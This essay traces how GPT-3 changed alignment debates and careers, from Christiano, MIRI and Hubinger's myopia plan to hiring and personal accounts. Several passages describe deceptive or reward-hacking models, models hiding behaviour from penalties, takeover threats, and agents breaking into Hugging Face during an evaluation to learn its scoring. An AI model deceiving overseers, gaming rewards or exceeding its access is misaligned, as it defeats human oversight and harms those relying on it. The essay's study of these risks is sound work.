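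Varied data should favour models that represent people over models of word patterns. If developers add millions of tweets to a training set of Wikipedia articles, a model of word patterns has to relearn almost everything, while a model that represents people needs only small additions. Gao suggested adding text in many languages, images, text in simple ciphers and automatically generated proofs. He called this mostly personal intuition and expected experiments to prove much of it wrong within a year.

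More importantly for new researchers, he could list experiments. In 2016 Christiano had written that people would need some good ideas before they even knew which experiments to run. Gao's suggestions included:

- looking inside GPT-2 and GPT-3 for a usable representation of what people value, which a later system could use as its reward. He gave the whole approach about a 10 per cent chance of working;
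- testing which prompts and training data make a model imitate people reliably;
- trying a small version of iterated amplification, a method associated with Christiano in which a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of a model, and the next model learns to imitate the combined result;
- training a model only on scientific text, in the hope that it would never understand people well enough to deceive them, and checking whether the missing text really left it ignorant.

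Gao wanted these to produce a model aligned well enough to help with the harder problem of controlling a superintelligence, not to solve that problem directly. One reason to start the experiments early was his worry that researchers would get little warning. A model might memorise trivia over several orders of magnitude of scale and then improve quickly at reasoning, with no obvious change in its loss.

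Few established researchers had changed direction by 2021. Shah wrote that year that the scaling hypothesis had affected AI safety mainly by making short timelines more fashionable. He knew of about three or four researchers who had changed what they worked on because of it, and said there might be others.

### Whether anyone can align such systems

MIRI's researchers mostly doubted that alignment was possible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied in 2016 that it is very hard to establish that a problem has no solution, because this requires ruling out every possible solution. Showing that nobody can break into a computer system is hard for a similar reason. He thought MIRI's arguments fell far short of that standard.

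He also thought it would be worth knowing whether MIRI was right. If it was, developers could not build prosaic AGI first and solve alignment quickly afterwards, so avoiding a catastrophe would depend on an agreement not to build it. AI researchers would probably want very strong evidence before seriously considering such an agreement, or a different way of building AI. If alignment turned out to be easy, researchers should be able to find a solution soon and move on. This is a good argument for starting, but it assumes the work will settle the question. Years of partial success might produce neither a reliable method nor a convincing proof that none exists.

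Christiano's reply also works better against a claim of impossibility than against a claim that nobody will find the solution in time. By 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, was making something closer to the second claim. He expected developers to be left with an enormous collection of numbers that they could not read, and no way to tell whether the system was planning to kill them. Evan Hubinger also worked at MIRI, but was more hopeful about existing methods. Hubinger (2021), in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, answered with a plan in eight steps:

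1. Describe a simple class of AI systems that can do everything people need from advanced AI but never have a reason to deceive.
2. Find a way to check whether a system that is not yet deceptive belongs to this class.
3. Find a training procedure that never takes a system out of the class.
4. Use the check early in training, before the model is capable of deception, to get a model into the class.
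5. Combine steps 3 and 4. If the model starts in the class and no training step removes it, the finished model is in the class too.
6. Test the finished model on many examples and retrain it wherever it fails. Since it does not deceive, good behaviour in the tests is real evidence.
7. Persuade the leading company to use this method, so that others copy it.
8. Use the resulting systems to help align the next ones.

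Hubinger's candidate for the class was a "myopic" agent, one that cares only about its next action and not the later consequences. Such an agent has no reason to behave well during training just so it can pursue some other goal afterwards. He expected step 2 to be the hardest.

Yudkowsky replied that step 1 was the whole difficulty. He compared it to belling the cat, after the fable in which the mice agree on a plan that none of them can carry out. He thought that to protect the world from other AI systems, an AI would have to do something like design molecular machines that work correctly over hours and days. Whatever produces that design, he argued, has to take distant consequences into account, even if its individual parts, like the transistors in a computer, do not.

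Hubinger answered that myopia describes what an agent wants and doesn't limit what it can think about. His example was a system that tries to give the same answer as an imaginary, trustworthy group, made up of a person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult more copies. To work out the group's answer, the system might have to think carefully about molecular machines and the distant future. But it would do this only to match the answer, and would not care what happened next.

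Other commenters questioned whether a system could plan usefully without also being deceptive. dxu, arguing from his understanding of Yudkowsky's position, said that deception comes from the same kind of reasoning as useful planning. An accurate imitation of a deceptive planner will deceive, and an imitation too crude to deceive will probably be too crude to plan. Hubinger's solution was to imitate something that does not deceive, such as the imaginary group, which would be impractical to run directly. He admitted that this group was probably not capable enough, but thought that many targets were more powerful and would still be safe for a myopic agent. In one of them, called imitative generalization, the system looks for the hypothesis that best combines plausibility, as the group would judge it, with fit to the data. dxu thought that such proposals only postponed the problem. Richard Ngo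 asked why a system trained to imitate the group would not simply adopt the group's long-term goals. Hubinger agreed that it probably would if developers did nothing else, which is why his plan needs steps 2 to 5.

His best evidence that myopia was possible was a decision rule called LCDT, under which an agent reasons as if its choices cannot influence other agents, and so has no reason to deceive anyone. Joe Collman agreed that the rule removed the incentive to deceive, but expected it to make the agent useless, because an agent simulating a group of people would reason terribly about the parts of the simulation that behave like agents.

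Hubinger set out to show a plausible route with no fundamental obstacle. He named targets he thought were safe and more powerful than the imaginary group, but he did not establish that any of them was powerful enough for the task Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky did not rule out such a target, and neither had an experiment that could decide the matter.

MIRI's Nate Soares later argued in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that developers who look inside a model will probably learn how to improve a bad architecture before they learn that the model has the wrong aims. He also argues that AI systems will be able to help with capabilities well before they can help with alignment. If so, prosaic alignment research could bring the danger closer. Christiano's proposal is open to this objection because he recommends working on the same systems that companies want to improve.

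Christiano expects researchers to get useful practice before the stakes are high. He thinks they can almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory, and he sees a better than even chance that they can study deception there too, if it turns out to be a problem. MIRI often compares training to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced people who use contraception. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison, because developers can choose what they select for and change it as they go. He thinks careful breeding for friendliness would probably keep working for AI well beyond human ability, though it could eventually fail.

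### Whether the work would transfer

In *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, delton137 suspected that the safety community was putting too much effort into aligning transformers, which he expected another architecture to replace soon. Some work, such as removing harmful material from training data, might carry over to the new architecture, but he thought nobody could predict how much of the rest would. Universities and companies were already working on aligning transformers, so he doubted that more money from the safety community was a good investment. He still favoured putting substantial resources into aligning them, because a model like GPT-3 could become one component of a dangerous system.

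Christiano partly anticipated this worry in 2016 when he argued that most proposals depend little on architecture. Learning from human preferences, for example, worked first with clips of behaviour and later with language models. A test that looks only at a system's behaviour should be easy to run on a new architecture, although its results might mean something different. A questionnaire that reliably identifies flattering language models might reveal nothing about a system that learned differently. Research that depends on reading a model's written reasoning would no longer apply if the next system did not reason in words.

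Language models may also help to design and supervise whatever replaces them. Their alignment would then matter even if the first really dangerous AI is of another kind, because a deceptive model could sabotage the work. A drawback is that their help would also make the new system arrive sooner. The question has not come up so far, because the leading systems of 2026 are still transformers.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

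Christiano reread his essay in the summer of 2026, when he became executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he had founded. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he calls it "a good description of 2026" and says he expects less change between today's systems and broadly superhuman AI than there has been since 2016. He is judging his own forecast, and he has a role at one of the companies building these systems, since the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI. But before the transformer existed, he described a large network with attention and memory, trained by reinforcement learning, and that design does resemble the systems companies now build.

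Christiano writes that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent. He estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. By "break down" he means that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. Otherwise the methods could work in principle, but he thinks developers might still fail by applying them badly.

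A commenter objected that there is hardly anything to break down. The commenter argued that most of what companies call alignment is ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks loosely associated with good behaviour, and that recent security incidents happened at roughly similar rates across companies that had invested very different amounts in alignment. Christiano counts adjustments to reinforcement learning among the existing methods and thinks they are more likely to help than the commenter does. They disagree about how such methods will work on much more capable systems, which nobody can observe yet.

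Shah's claim that reward matters little fitted GPT-3, but it fits newer models less well because companies have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning. Christiano's main worry in 2026 is again about models that seek reward. Penalising bad behaviour may only teach them to avoid the penalty, for example by hiding what they do, and he thinks evidence from the last few years has made this more likely. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Christiano sees no conceptual difference between a model that does this for reward and a more capable one that tries to take over a government.

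Training data also matters, as Shah and Gao expected. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that training a model on documents that merely discuss reward hacking can make it more likely to reward hack. Researchers also train models on tasks they know can be cheated and observe what else the models learn. This work supports Christiano's expectation that people could study reward hacking in the laboratory, but removing it is harder than studying it.

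Christiano has moved some way towards MIRI's view that alignment needs deeper understanding. He now says that in 2016 he underrated scientific understanding and focused too much on inventing new methods, and he thinks such understanding should be the large majority of alignment work. He traces the alignment problem to the fact that nobody knows why a neural network works. Anyone can give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 a set of mathematics problems and count the correct answers, but nobody can calculate the score by analysing the network. Without such analysis, developers cannot tell which change in circumstances will make a model stop behaving well.

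Christiano still differs from MIRI's 2018 position in that he does not want to replace gradient descent. ARC hopes to use it to search for explanations of trained networks, on the assumption that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the network. Christiano thinks this assumption has less than an even chance of being true, and he gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. ARC currently cannot fully explain even the simplest networks it studies.

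## Why the new forecast became a reason to change jobs

Someone who believes that scaling may soon produce transformative AI needs further reasons to work on alignment. The decision also depends on how much more the work matters if AI comes early (urgency), whether anyone knows how to do something useful (tractability), how few people are already doing it (neglect), and whether the person would be good at it (personal fit). GPT-3 affected all four by very different amounts.

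### Urgency

In the 2010s someone could take the risk from AI seriously and still have good reason to put off working on it. Toby Ord made this argument in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. A person who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that the main danger lay elsewhere, or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway. In a survey that Ord cited, the median expert expected an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. He thought that with so much time left, specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. In the meantime, people could do more good by recruiting others, gaining skills and influence, and working out which problems to work on.

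GPT-3 weakened this argument by suggesting that AI might come sooner and giving some idea of what it might look like. Christiano's guess that alignment work counts about ten times as much if AI arrives within 15 years is compatible with Ord's view, because Ord assumed that much of the risk lay decades away and Christiano was asking what follows if it doesn't. Someone who accepts both arguments has to decide how likely AI is to arrive early.

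Danny Hernandez, who measured trends in AI progress at OpenAI and later worked at Anthropic, said in Clearer Thinking's *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023) that improvements in hardware and algorithms were steady enough to "bet a big career jump on". He expected both to keep improving at their current rates for perhaps 10 or 20 years. He also gave at least a 10 per cent chance that within about ten years AI could do his job and everyone else's at his company. But he said individual abilities were much harder to extrapolate than these inputs to AI, and he expected growth in spending to taper off at some point.

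### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that before GPT-3 an engineer gives early prosaic AGI a 10 per cent chance. Let a year of alignment work be worth 1 unit if AGI does not come early and, using Christiano's guess, 10 units if it does:

value before = 0.10 × 10 + 0.90 × 1 = 1.9

Now suppose that results like GPT-3's are three times likelier in a world where early prosaic AGI is coming than in one where it is not. By Bayes' rule, the engineer should multiply the odds by three. They go from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25 per cent:

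value after = 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 1 = 3.25

A year's work is now worth about 1.7 times as much. The same evidence has less effect on people who start with very low or very high probabilities.

| Probability before | Probability after | Value before | Value after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.09 | 1.26 | 1.16 times |
| 10% | 25% | 1.90 | 3.25 | 1.71 times |
| 50% | 75% | 5.50 | 7.75 | 1.41 times |
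| 80% | 92% | 8.20 | 9.31 | 1.14 times |

People who already expected early AGI had most of their reason to move into alignment research before GPT-3 came out, and people who dismissed the idea still had little reason to move afterwards.

A factor of three is fairly generous. The LessWrong commenter who went from 20 to 30 per cent after reading the GPT-3 paper was treating its results as about 1.7 times likelier if transformative AI was close. With a factor of 1.7, the engineer's value rises only from 1.9 to 2.44. Raising Christiano's multiplier has a limited effect too. Even if work counted a million times more in the early case, a factor of three would increase its value at most 2.5-fold, because that is how much it increases the probability.

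The engineer also has to compare the result with other uses of the same year. The new forecast changes the decision from staying to moving only if their present job and donations together do between 1.9 and 3.25 units of good, which is a fairly narrow range. If those are worth less, the engineer should have moved already, and if they are worth more, the engineer should still stay. This assumes that the engineer can do the work and get the job.

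### Tractability

In November 2021 Andy Jones, who had written the post about an AI overhang and now worked at Anthropic, published *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*. He argued that GPT-3 had given AI safety an experimental branch, because researchers could now run tests on a real, though weak, system as well as predict what might go wrong with advanced AI.

Jones thought it plausible that models like GPT-3 already had some of the faults that would make later systems dangerous. He also thought it plausible that fixing those faults in GPT-3 would help to fix them later. Both have to be true for the work to help in the way he hoped, so someone who gives each step an even chance should give the work only a one-in-four chance of carrying over. GPT-3 showed that researchers could run experiments, but it provided very little evidence about whether the solutions would still work in a much more capable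 system.

Many people also could not run the new experiments themselves. Outsiders could send GPT-3 prompts through OpenAI's API, but anyone who wanted to look inside a model of that size had to join a laboratory or help build one. Many engineers therefore had to change employers to do this kind of work.

### Neglect

The field was still tiny when GPT-3 came out. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an essay from around that time, counts 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical research, since late 2018. Its author knew of 37 who worked on the subject full-time. But the essay also credits academics outside this community with a great deal of relevant work, so counting only self-described safety researchers makes the problem look more neglected than it was.

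GPT-3 created a shortage of people in AI safety with experience on large software projects. Jones wrote that few people in the field had any, because they hadn't needed it until about 18 months earlier.

Christiano's multiplier of ten already accounts for neglect, so the worked example should not be multiplied by a further factor for it. Neglect also shrinks as people respond to it. If the value of one more researcher is inversely proportional to the number already working, the field has to grow by only 71 per cent to cancel the whole gain from 1.9 to 3.25. Everyone who read the GPT-3 paper had the same evidence, so an engineer who decided to move should have expected others to do the same.

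### Why engineers in particular

Jones argues that engineers were needed partly because experiments on large models ran on custom code, in projects of between several hundred thousand and several million lines. In an older style of research, a scientist wrote a rough prototype and passed it to engineers to rebuild properly, but with large models even the prototype took serious engineering.

Anthropic drew no firm line between researchers and engineers. Jones pointed out that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were both engineers. Some of Anthropic's purest engineers spent weeks studying learning curves and testing changes to model designs, while one of its purest researchers had just spent a week rewriting the code that lets programs on different machines call one another. Jones thought many engineers assumed that engineers only did the tidying up, so they applied for research posts and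 then did badly when employers judged them as researchers.

Jones offered a simple test with two parts. The first was whether the reader could, given a few weeks, add a feature to a major machine-learning library such as PyTorch or fix a serious bug in it. Programmers submit such a change as a pull request, which the library's maintainers review before accepting it. In a recruiting email later that month, Jones wrote that pull requests of this kind were "what all our research reduces to". The second part was whether the reader could give a thoughtful answer to a question about AI and the future.

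Applicants only had to be great software engineers and easy to get on with. Experience with numerical computing or with programs that run across many machines was useful but optional, as was being comfortable with research papers. Jones also listed caring about AI safety as optional, although he had begun by saying that Anthropic was short of "aligned" engineers. One commenter asked why the engineers had to be aligned, since the company would surely attract talented people who were not.

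Other readers thought the essay was too vague, and one asked what "great" meant. Jones answered that he and several colleagues had tried to define it but had focused on details and lost sight of the main point. Another reader was surprised to hear of a shortage, because most of the people they met at effective altruism gatherings in Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area seemed to be software engineers. Jones said some of them didn't know engineers were needed, many had the wrong kind of experience, and Anthropic wanted "very, very good" engineers.

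### Earlier advice to engineers

This route was known before Jones. 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) said that some safety teams would hire software engineers with no machine-learning experience if they could pass a Google software interview. Other posts also required at least 200 hours of practice at building and debugging learning algorithms. The guide suggested picking one subfield, reading a few dozen of its main papers and reproducing some of the algorithms. Daniel Ziegler did this with a housemate for about six weeks in 2018 before joining OpenAI's safety team. They read 20 to 30 papers and spent 2 to 10 days on each algorithm.

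The guide lists four subfields to choose from: deep reinforcement learning, defences against inputs designed to fool a network, proofs that a network is reliable, and interpretability. It does not list language models. In February 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note, citing Jones, that the need for engineers seemed even greater and that they could enter the field with less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implied. A good programmer could already make the move before GPT-3. The main changes since 2018 were the number of openings and the kind of system to learn about.

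### What employers want now that AI writes code

Jones's test has become less useful because AI can now do much of what it measures. Tristan Hume describes a similar problem with a hiring test he wrote for Anthropic in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026). Candidates had to speed up a program running on a simulated chip, and over 1,000 people took the test from early 2024 onwards. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 beat almost all of them within the four-hour limit. Hume made the test harder and cut it to two hours, but Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best human score. He replaced the test with puzzles in a tiny, unusual programming language. The model failed these puzzles, but they are less like the actual job.

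Hume still wanted more strong engineers. Their work had shifted towards difficult debugging, designing systems and checking that they are correct, and simplifying code Claude had written. He hires people to make models run faster, but they work on the same kind of software as people who work on alignment.

Google DeepMind has changed its interviews as well. In a recent hiring post, its safety team says it mostly cares how productive engineers are with AI coding agents. Candidates may use the agents without limit in every engineering interview, and the team expects most candidates who choose not to use them to fail. It does not set the short programming puzzles that technology companies have long used, so Google's 2018 interviews are no longer much of a guide to what the team wants. The team also looks for people who already believe that AGI may come soon and may threaten humanity, and who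 can choose their own direction when nobody knows the right answer.

In an undated advertisement, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, Anthropic asks for someone who is "both a scientist and an engineer". Applicants should have substantial engineering experience, some experience of AI research projects and some familiarity with technical safety research. Jones had treated the last two as extras. Anthropic does add that nobody needs every skill listed.

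MATS Research, which trains new alignment researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025. The interviewees said that experienced engineers notice and correct an AI system's bad program design, while junior engineers often accept the code and build something that others have to rewrite. They expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out other people's plans. They said they would pay more for research taste, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running. These are impressions rather than measurements, and nobody has formally checked an earlier round of such predictions.

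Engineers may no longer be the scarcest people. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of organisations working on advanced AI named the people they found hardest to hire: chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI.

### Reasons to stay put

Retraining takes time and often means giving up a salary. Jones told one programmer that someone who already knew calculus, linear algebra and probability would need the equivalent of a few months' full-time study, and that he found it hard to predict how long others would take. He had planned a companion piece on how to reach the standard, but found the subject much harder than he expected. Anthropic also wanted its staff in San Francisco for at least a quarter of each month. Retraining uses a larger share of the remaining time when AI is expected sooner, which is also when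 the work is most urgent. If AI is four years away, a year of retraining uses a quarter of the time left.

People who retrain for alignment research may still not find a position. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. The main shortage is of senior researchers who can supervise newcomers, and more funding does not quickly increase their number. MATS Research found that employers rely above all on a recommendation from someone they trust who has worked with the candidate, which an engineer from an unrelated company is unlikely to have. In 2021 there were fewer places as well as fewer people competing for them.

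The forecast may be wrong. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that doubles the pace of scientific progress and could take over the world if misaligned. His 80 per cent range runs from 3 to 100 years. He thinks the world should do more to prepare for early AI, but that people who already work on AI risk may have gone from hedging against early AI to betting on it.

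Ord counts a major career change among the projects that take years to produce results. He sees about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a project that needs five years keeps roughly 80 per cent of its value. An engineer could conclude from this that there is probably still time to retrain, while a civil servant or doctoral student could conclude that a slower plan may be worth finishing. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview, lists among its common mistakes treating uncertainty as permission to carry on as usual, and choosing the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that does the most good. An engineer who leaves a job they do well mainly to avoid feeling guilty later would be making the second mistake.

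The leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed thought one to three years of relevant experience, plus a course or fellowship, could be enough for jobs outside technical research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that only a few dozen people worldwide decide which AI safety projects to fund, too few for the size of the field. Someone with a well-paid job can keep it and donate instead, and Ord's 2014 essay gives the best argument for doing so. A donor can give to a different problem if the forecast proves wrong, while knowing how to debug a particular kind of model may not be much use elsewhere. Donating looked like a weaker option for the engineers Jones had in mind, since he said Anthropic's safety work was short of people like them.

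### The weakest step

Even if the forecast shows that alignment work has become more valuable, one more applicant may not add much to it. If a laboratory would otherwise have hired someone else, the applicant adds only the difference between their work and that person's. In the worked example, a year in the job adds 3.25 units if the post would otherwise have stayed empty. If the next candidate would have done 90 per cent as well, it adds only about 0.3, plus any extra good that candidate does by staying in the field.

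That is a tenfold difference, while the evidence from GPT-3 changed the value of the work by a factor of 1.7. Jones's claim that jobs were going unfilled should therefore have mattered more to an engineer in 2021 than the forecast did. He was in a good position to know, and he said several other organisations had told him the same, but he was also recruiting for his employer. Readers could check part of the claim by applying, which takes far less effort than retraining.

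The job also has to make AI safer. A commenter on Jones's essay was surprised to see Cohere, a company that builds language models, mentioned alongside safety laboratories, because its website seemed to be about preventing everyday misuse rather than catastrophe. Some critics think that even safety staff at such companies speed up the technology they worry about. Hernandez also made his claim conditional, calling this the most valuable work a person could do if they could do it effectively.

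## First-hand accounts from people who moved

A few people have publicly described how GPT-3 led them to change what they worked on. Some moved into technical alignment research, and others began advising governments or studying how AI affects its users.

### Andy Jones

Andy Jones left the most precise record. He first wrote "AI anxiety" in his diary on 3 June 2020, six days after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, next to a link to Gwern Branwen's May newsletter. He mentioned the entry in the comments under his July 2020 post on the AI overhang. As a newcomer, he found it hard to criticise people who had worked on AI safety for years, but he thought much of their work would help make a hypothetical kind of AI safe, not the prosaic kind companies were building.

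Another commenter gave reasons why those researchers might keep their current direction. They might consider prosaic alignment hopeless and prefer to prepare for a world in which AGI comes late. Changing direction might also reduce their productivity for a long time (the commenter's example was a factor of 0.6), and there were few projects ready for them to join. Jones had less to lose by changing direction, having no earlier safety research to give up.

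He began as an independent researcher in London, funded by the grant-maker Survival & Flourishing, and chose a question that someone without a laboratory could study. Towards Data Science's *AI Safety and the Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2021 podcast interview with him, points out that an independent safety researcher could not afford to train a model of GPT-3's size. But such a researcher might not need to if small experiments reliably predicted the results of large ones.

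Kaplan and colleagues had varied the size of the model and kept the task the same. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones also varied the difficulty of the task. He used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect their own two sides. A larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules. He trained the players with AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a neural network plays against itself and searches through possible moves to improve on its first choice.

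He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged in size from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 copies at different stages of training and had them play each other, with 1,024 games per pairing. To set the top of the scale, he played the best ones against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes. Training took about 500 hours on ordinary rented graphics cards.

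Jones measured strength in Elo, the chess rating system, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. For each board he then plotted the best rating that any network had reached with a given amount of compute. The curve had the same shape every time. It stayed flat while the networks played no better than chance, rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and levelled off at perfect play. The fitted curves gave some simple rules:

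- On the rising part, ten times the compute adds about 500 Elo, so a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the games.
- Making the board one row and one column larger multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Going from 3×3 to 9×9 takes six such steps, which multiplies it by 7⁶, or about 118,000.
- The compute needed to do any better than random play grows fourfold with each step, or about 4,000-fold over the whole range.

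For his main test, Jones refitted the curves using only boards up to a certain size and compared the predictions with the results on larger boards. The error was small from the start and shrank exponentially as he added more boards to the fit. He also found no sudden improvements, though he had wondered whether a network would make one on reaching some key insight.

Two ideas in the paper came from people at the centre of the scaling debate. Jared Kaplan suggested comparing compute spent on training with compute spent on choosing a move. Jones found that a network with ten times as much training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. Companies later used a similar trade-off when they let language models reason for longer before answering. Paul Christiano noticed that the two-thirds figure matches a much simpler game, in which each player draws random numbers and the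 highest number wins. A player who draws twice as many numbers as the other wins two times out of three.

The result is clean, but Hex is an easy case because it has simple rules, a known standard of perfect play, and a difficulty that can be changed by altering one number. Nobody knows how to measure honesty or deception on such a scale, and Jones warned that even the smoothness of the result might be specific to Hex. Still, he published a scaling experiment ten months after he first began worrying about AI. By November 2021 he was at Anthropic and recruiting engineers. Kaplan, one of the company's founders, knew Jones's work before Jones joined.

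Around the time the paper came out, a reader asked Jones whether he still believed in the overhang. He replied that nobody else he knew had "dropped everything" for a career in AI safety when GPT-3 came out. This surprised him, because he would have expected some of them to react as he did.

### EleutherAI and Conjecture

Connor Leahy had already worked on a GPT-2 project of his own when he read the GPT-3 paper. In *Connor Leahy on Deep Learning*, a 2021 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he describes being astonished by the paper, most of all by how much OpenAI had gained just by making GPT-2 larger. He concluded that very large models would shape the future of technology and that they carried severe risks.

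In July 2020 Leahy suggested on a chat server that it would be fun to build a model like GPT-3. Somebody replied "this but unironically", and Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up their own server, which became EleutherAI. Most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They trained their first models on Google's chips, which Leahy could use for free through a research programme, and compiled about 800 gigabytes of text called the Pile. In 2021 they released models with 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters. A later model had 20 billion, about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

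Leahy told The Jim Rutt Show that he needed a large model for his safety research. The behaviour he wanted to study did not show up clearly in small models, and OpenAI would not let outsiders examine GPT-3. Jones had tried to get around this problem by using small systems to predict large ones. EleutherAI instead built a larger system and gave it away.

EleutherAI's accounts of its motives differ in emphasis. In a July 2021 retrospective, the group says it began as a tinkering project by bored people in a pandemic, but also that safety research was always a primary motivation. Leahy later said on the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3* podcast that it started as a hobby. Both could be true, since people can worry about AI and also enjoy building it. But the retrospective came out after the group published its first alignment research, Gao's essay on scaling, and by then it was natural to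 see the hobby as preparation.

Shivanshu Purohit, a machine-learning engineer, is a clearer example of someone who had not thought about safety before. He heard of EleutherAI in August 2020, while annoyed at not having access to OpenAI's API, and was curious how a group of strangers could hope to copy GPT-3. GPT-3 brought him there, but in the same retrospective he writes that he focused on AI safety "for the first time in my life" because of the group's interest in alignment. He later became one of three people running the non-profit institute that EleutherAI set up, where more than twenty regular contributors found full-time research jobs.

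Leahy changed jobs almost two years after GPT-3's release. In April 2022 he, Black and Gabriel Alfour announced Conjecture, an alignment research company. In a farewell message published by EleutherAI, Leahy wrote that AI was advancing rapidly while the alignment problem was far from solved, and that EleutherAI had given him the skills and friendships he needed for the next step. The message does not mention GPT-3, so the evidence connecting the model to Conjecture comes from what he had said in 2021.

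Alfour had designed a programming language and founded a French cryptocurrency consultancy. According to a biography on the Clearer Thinking podcast's website, he became increasingly worried about catastrophic risks after using GPT-3, studied AI, and met Leahy at EleutherAI. This is the podcast's summary, so it is weaker evidence than Leahy's or Purohit's own words. According to ControlAI's *Gabriel Alfour* page, he has since helped found that campaign group, which moved part of his work from research to public persuasion.

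### Jeremie and Edouard Harris

The Harris brothers, both trained as physicists, moved mainly into policy. Jeremie left his doctorate to start a company with Edouard, who had finished his. Their first product recommended restaurants, but few people wanted it. They then founded SharpestMinds, which matches aspiring data scientists with mentors who get paid only if the student finds a job.

In SuperDataScience's *AGI* (2022), a podcast from April of that year, Jeremie dates their interest in AI safety to about 2015, when they read a two-part article on the blog Wait But Why. They did not change jobs then, and he describes SharpestMinds as partly a way to learn about the technology and about building organisations. (The same article had led the podcast's host, Jon Krohn, to leave a corporate job for a machine-learning company, so people could take the danger seriously and go to work on building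 AI.)

Jeremie calls GPT-3 the brothers' "Aha" moment. He regarded it as the first single system that could reason generally. He saw no obvious reason why scaling should stop working, and believed that AI systems were growing tenfold every year. The brothers left SharpestMinds and founded Mercurius, an AI safety company.

In the interview, Jeremie said that GPT-3 had about 2 per cent as many parameters as the human brain has synapses. Krohn looked it up and said 0.02 per cent, and Jeremie settled on 0.2 per cent, which is about right if the brain has 100 trillion synapses. He thought the error hardly mattered, since at tenfold growth a year it would delay his worry by only twelve months. He had good reason to expect larger models, but he expected them too soon, because the largest training runs were growing less than tenfold a year. Nearly two years after GPT-3, PaLM had used only eight times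 as much compute.

Jeremie told SuperDataScience that AGI was very likely by 2030 or 2035. By then he had briefed senior officials in Canada, Britain and the United States. In 2024, when GZERO interviewed him for *Avoiding extinction*, he was chief executive of Gladstone AI, a four-person firm that had written a report on AI risk for the US State Department. For the report, the firm interviewed more than 200 people in and around the AI industry. Edouard has also done technical research on whether advanced AI tends to seek power by default, which he discussed in October 2022 on Towards Data Science, the podcast Jeremie hosted.

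Jeremie's two accounts agree that GPT-3 started the move, but the second is neater. It leaves out his seven-year interest in safety and adds that after GPT-3 "it was already clear that a ChatGPT moment was coming". Branwen, by contrast, thinks nobody saw that moment coming. The 2022 recording proves that Jeremie predicted more capable models before ChatGPT came out, but his memory of expecting that particular moment may be partly hindsight. GZERO also shortened the interview, so he may have said more about the years before GPT-3.

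### Deep Ganguli

Deep Ganguli was research director at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, where part of his job was to anticipate how AI would affect society. In *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, an article for The Verge, Field (2025) reports that one night in May 2020 someone alerted him to the GPT-3 paper, which had come out on 28 May. The model was doing things he had not thought possible, and the graphs showed no sign that progress was slowing. He imagined the next five years, felt that the changes would be immeasurable, and decided that he had to get involved.

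These are Field's words, not Ganguli's, and they appeared five and a half years after the event. Some details have probably become less exact in the retelling. For example, Field describes GPT-3 as potentially ten times more advanced than any other model, but it actually had ten times as many parameters. There is evidence from the time, though, that Ganguli took GPT-3 seriously. His website lists the report on a workshop about the model among his publications, and that report appeared in early 2021, before he changed jobs.

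Ganguli's friend Jack Clark, formerly OpenAI's policy director, then recruited him to Anthropic, where he started a team to study the effects of AI on society. He was its only member until February 2023. By December 2025 it had nine people, in a company of more than 2,000. The team built Clio, a system that groups users' conversations by topic so that researchers can see what people use Anthropic's models for without reading individual chats. With Clio they found a network of bots producing spam that the company's filters had missed. Ganguli told Field that he valued access to this kind of data, which he could not have studied otherwise.

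Ganguli's team studies what happens to people and institutions when they use AI, which is not alignment research in the usual sense. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page lists alignment as a separate team. There is some overlap, since one of Ganguli's colleagues has moved to the alignment team and Ganguli was the first author of Anthropic's 2022 paper on how predictable large models are. In March 2026 his team became part of the Anthropic Institute, a group of about 30 people under Clark. The institute also covers security and the economy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*.

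### The GPT-3 developers who founded Anthropic

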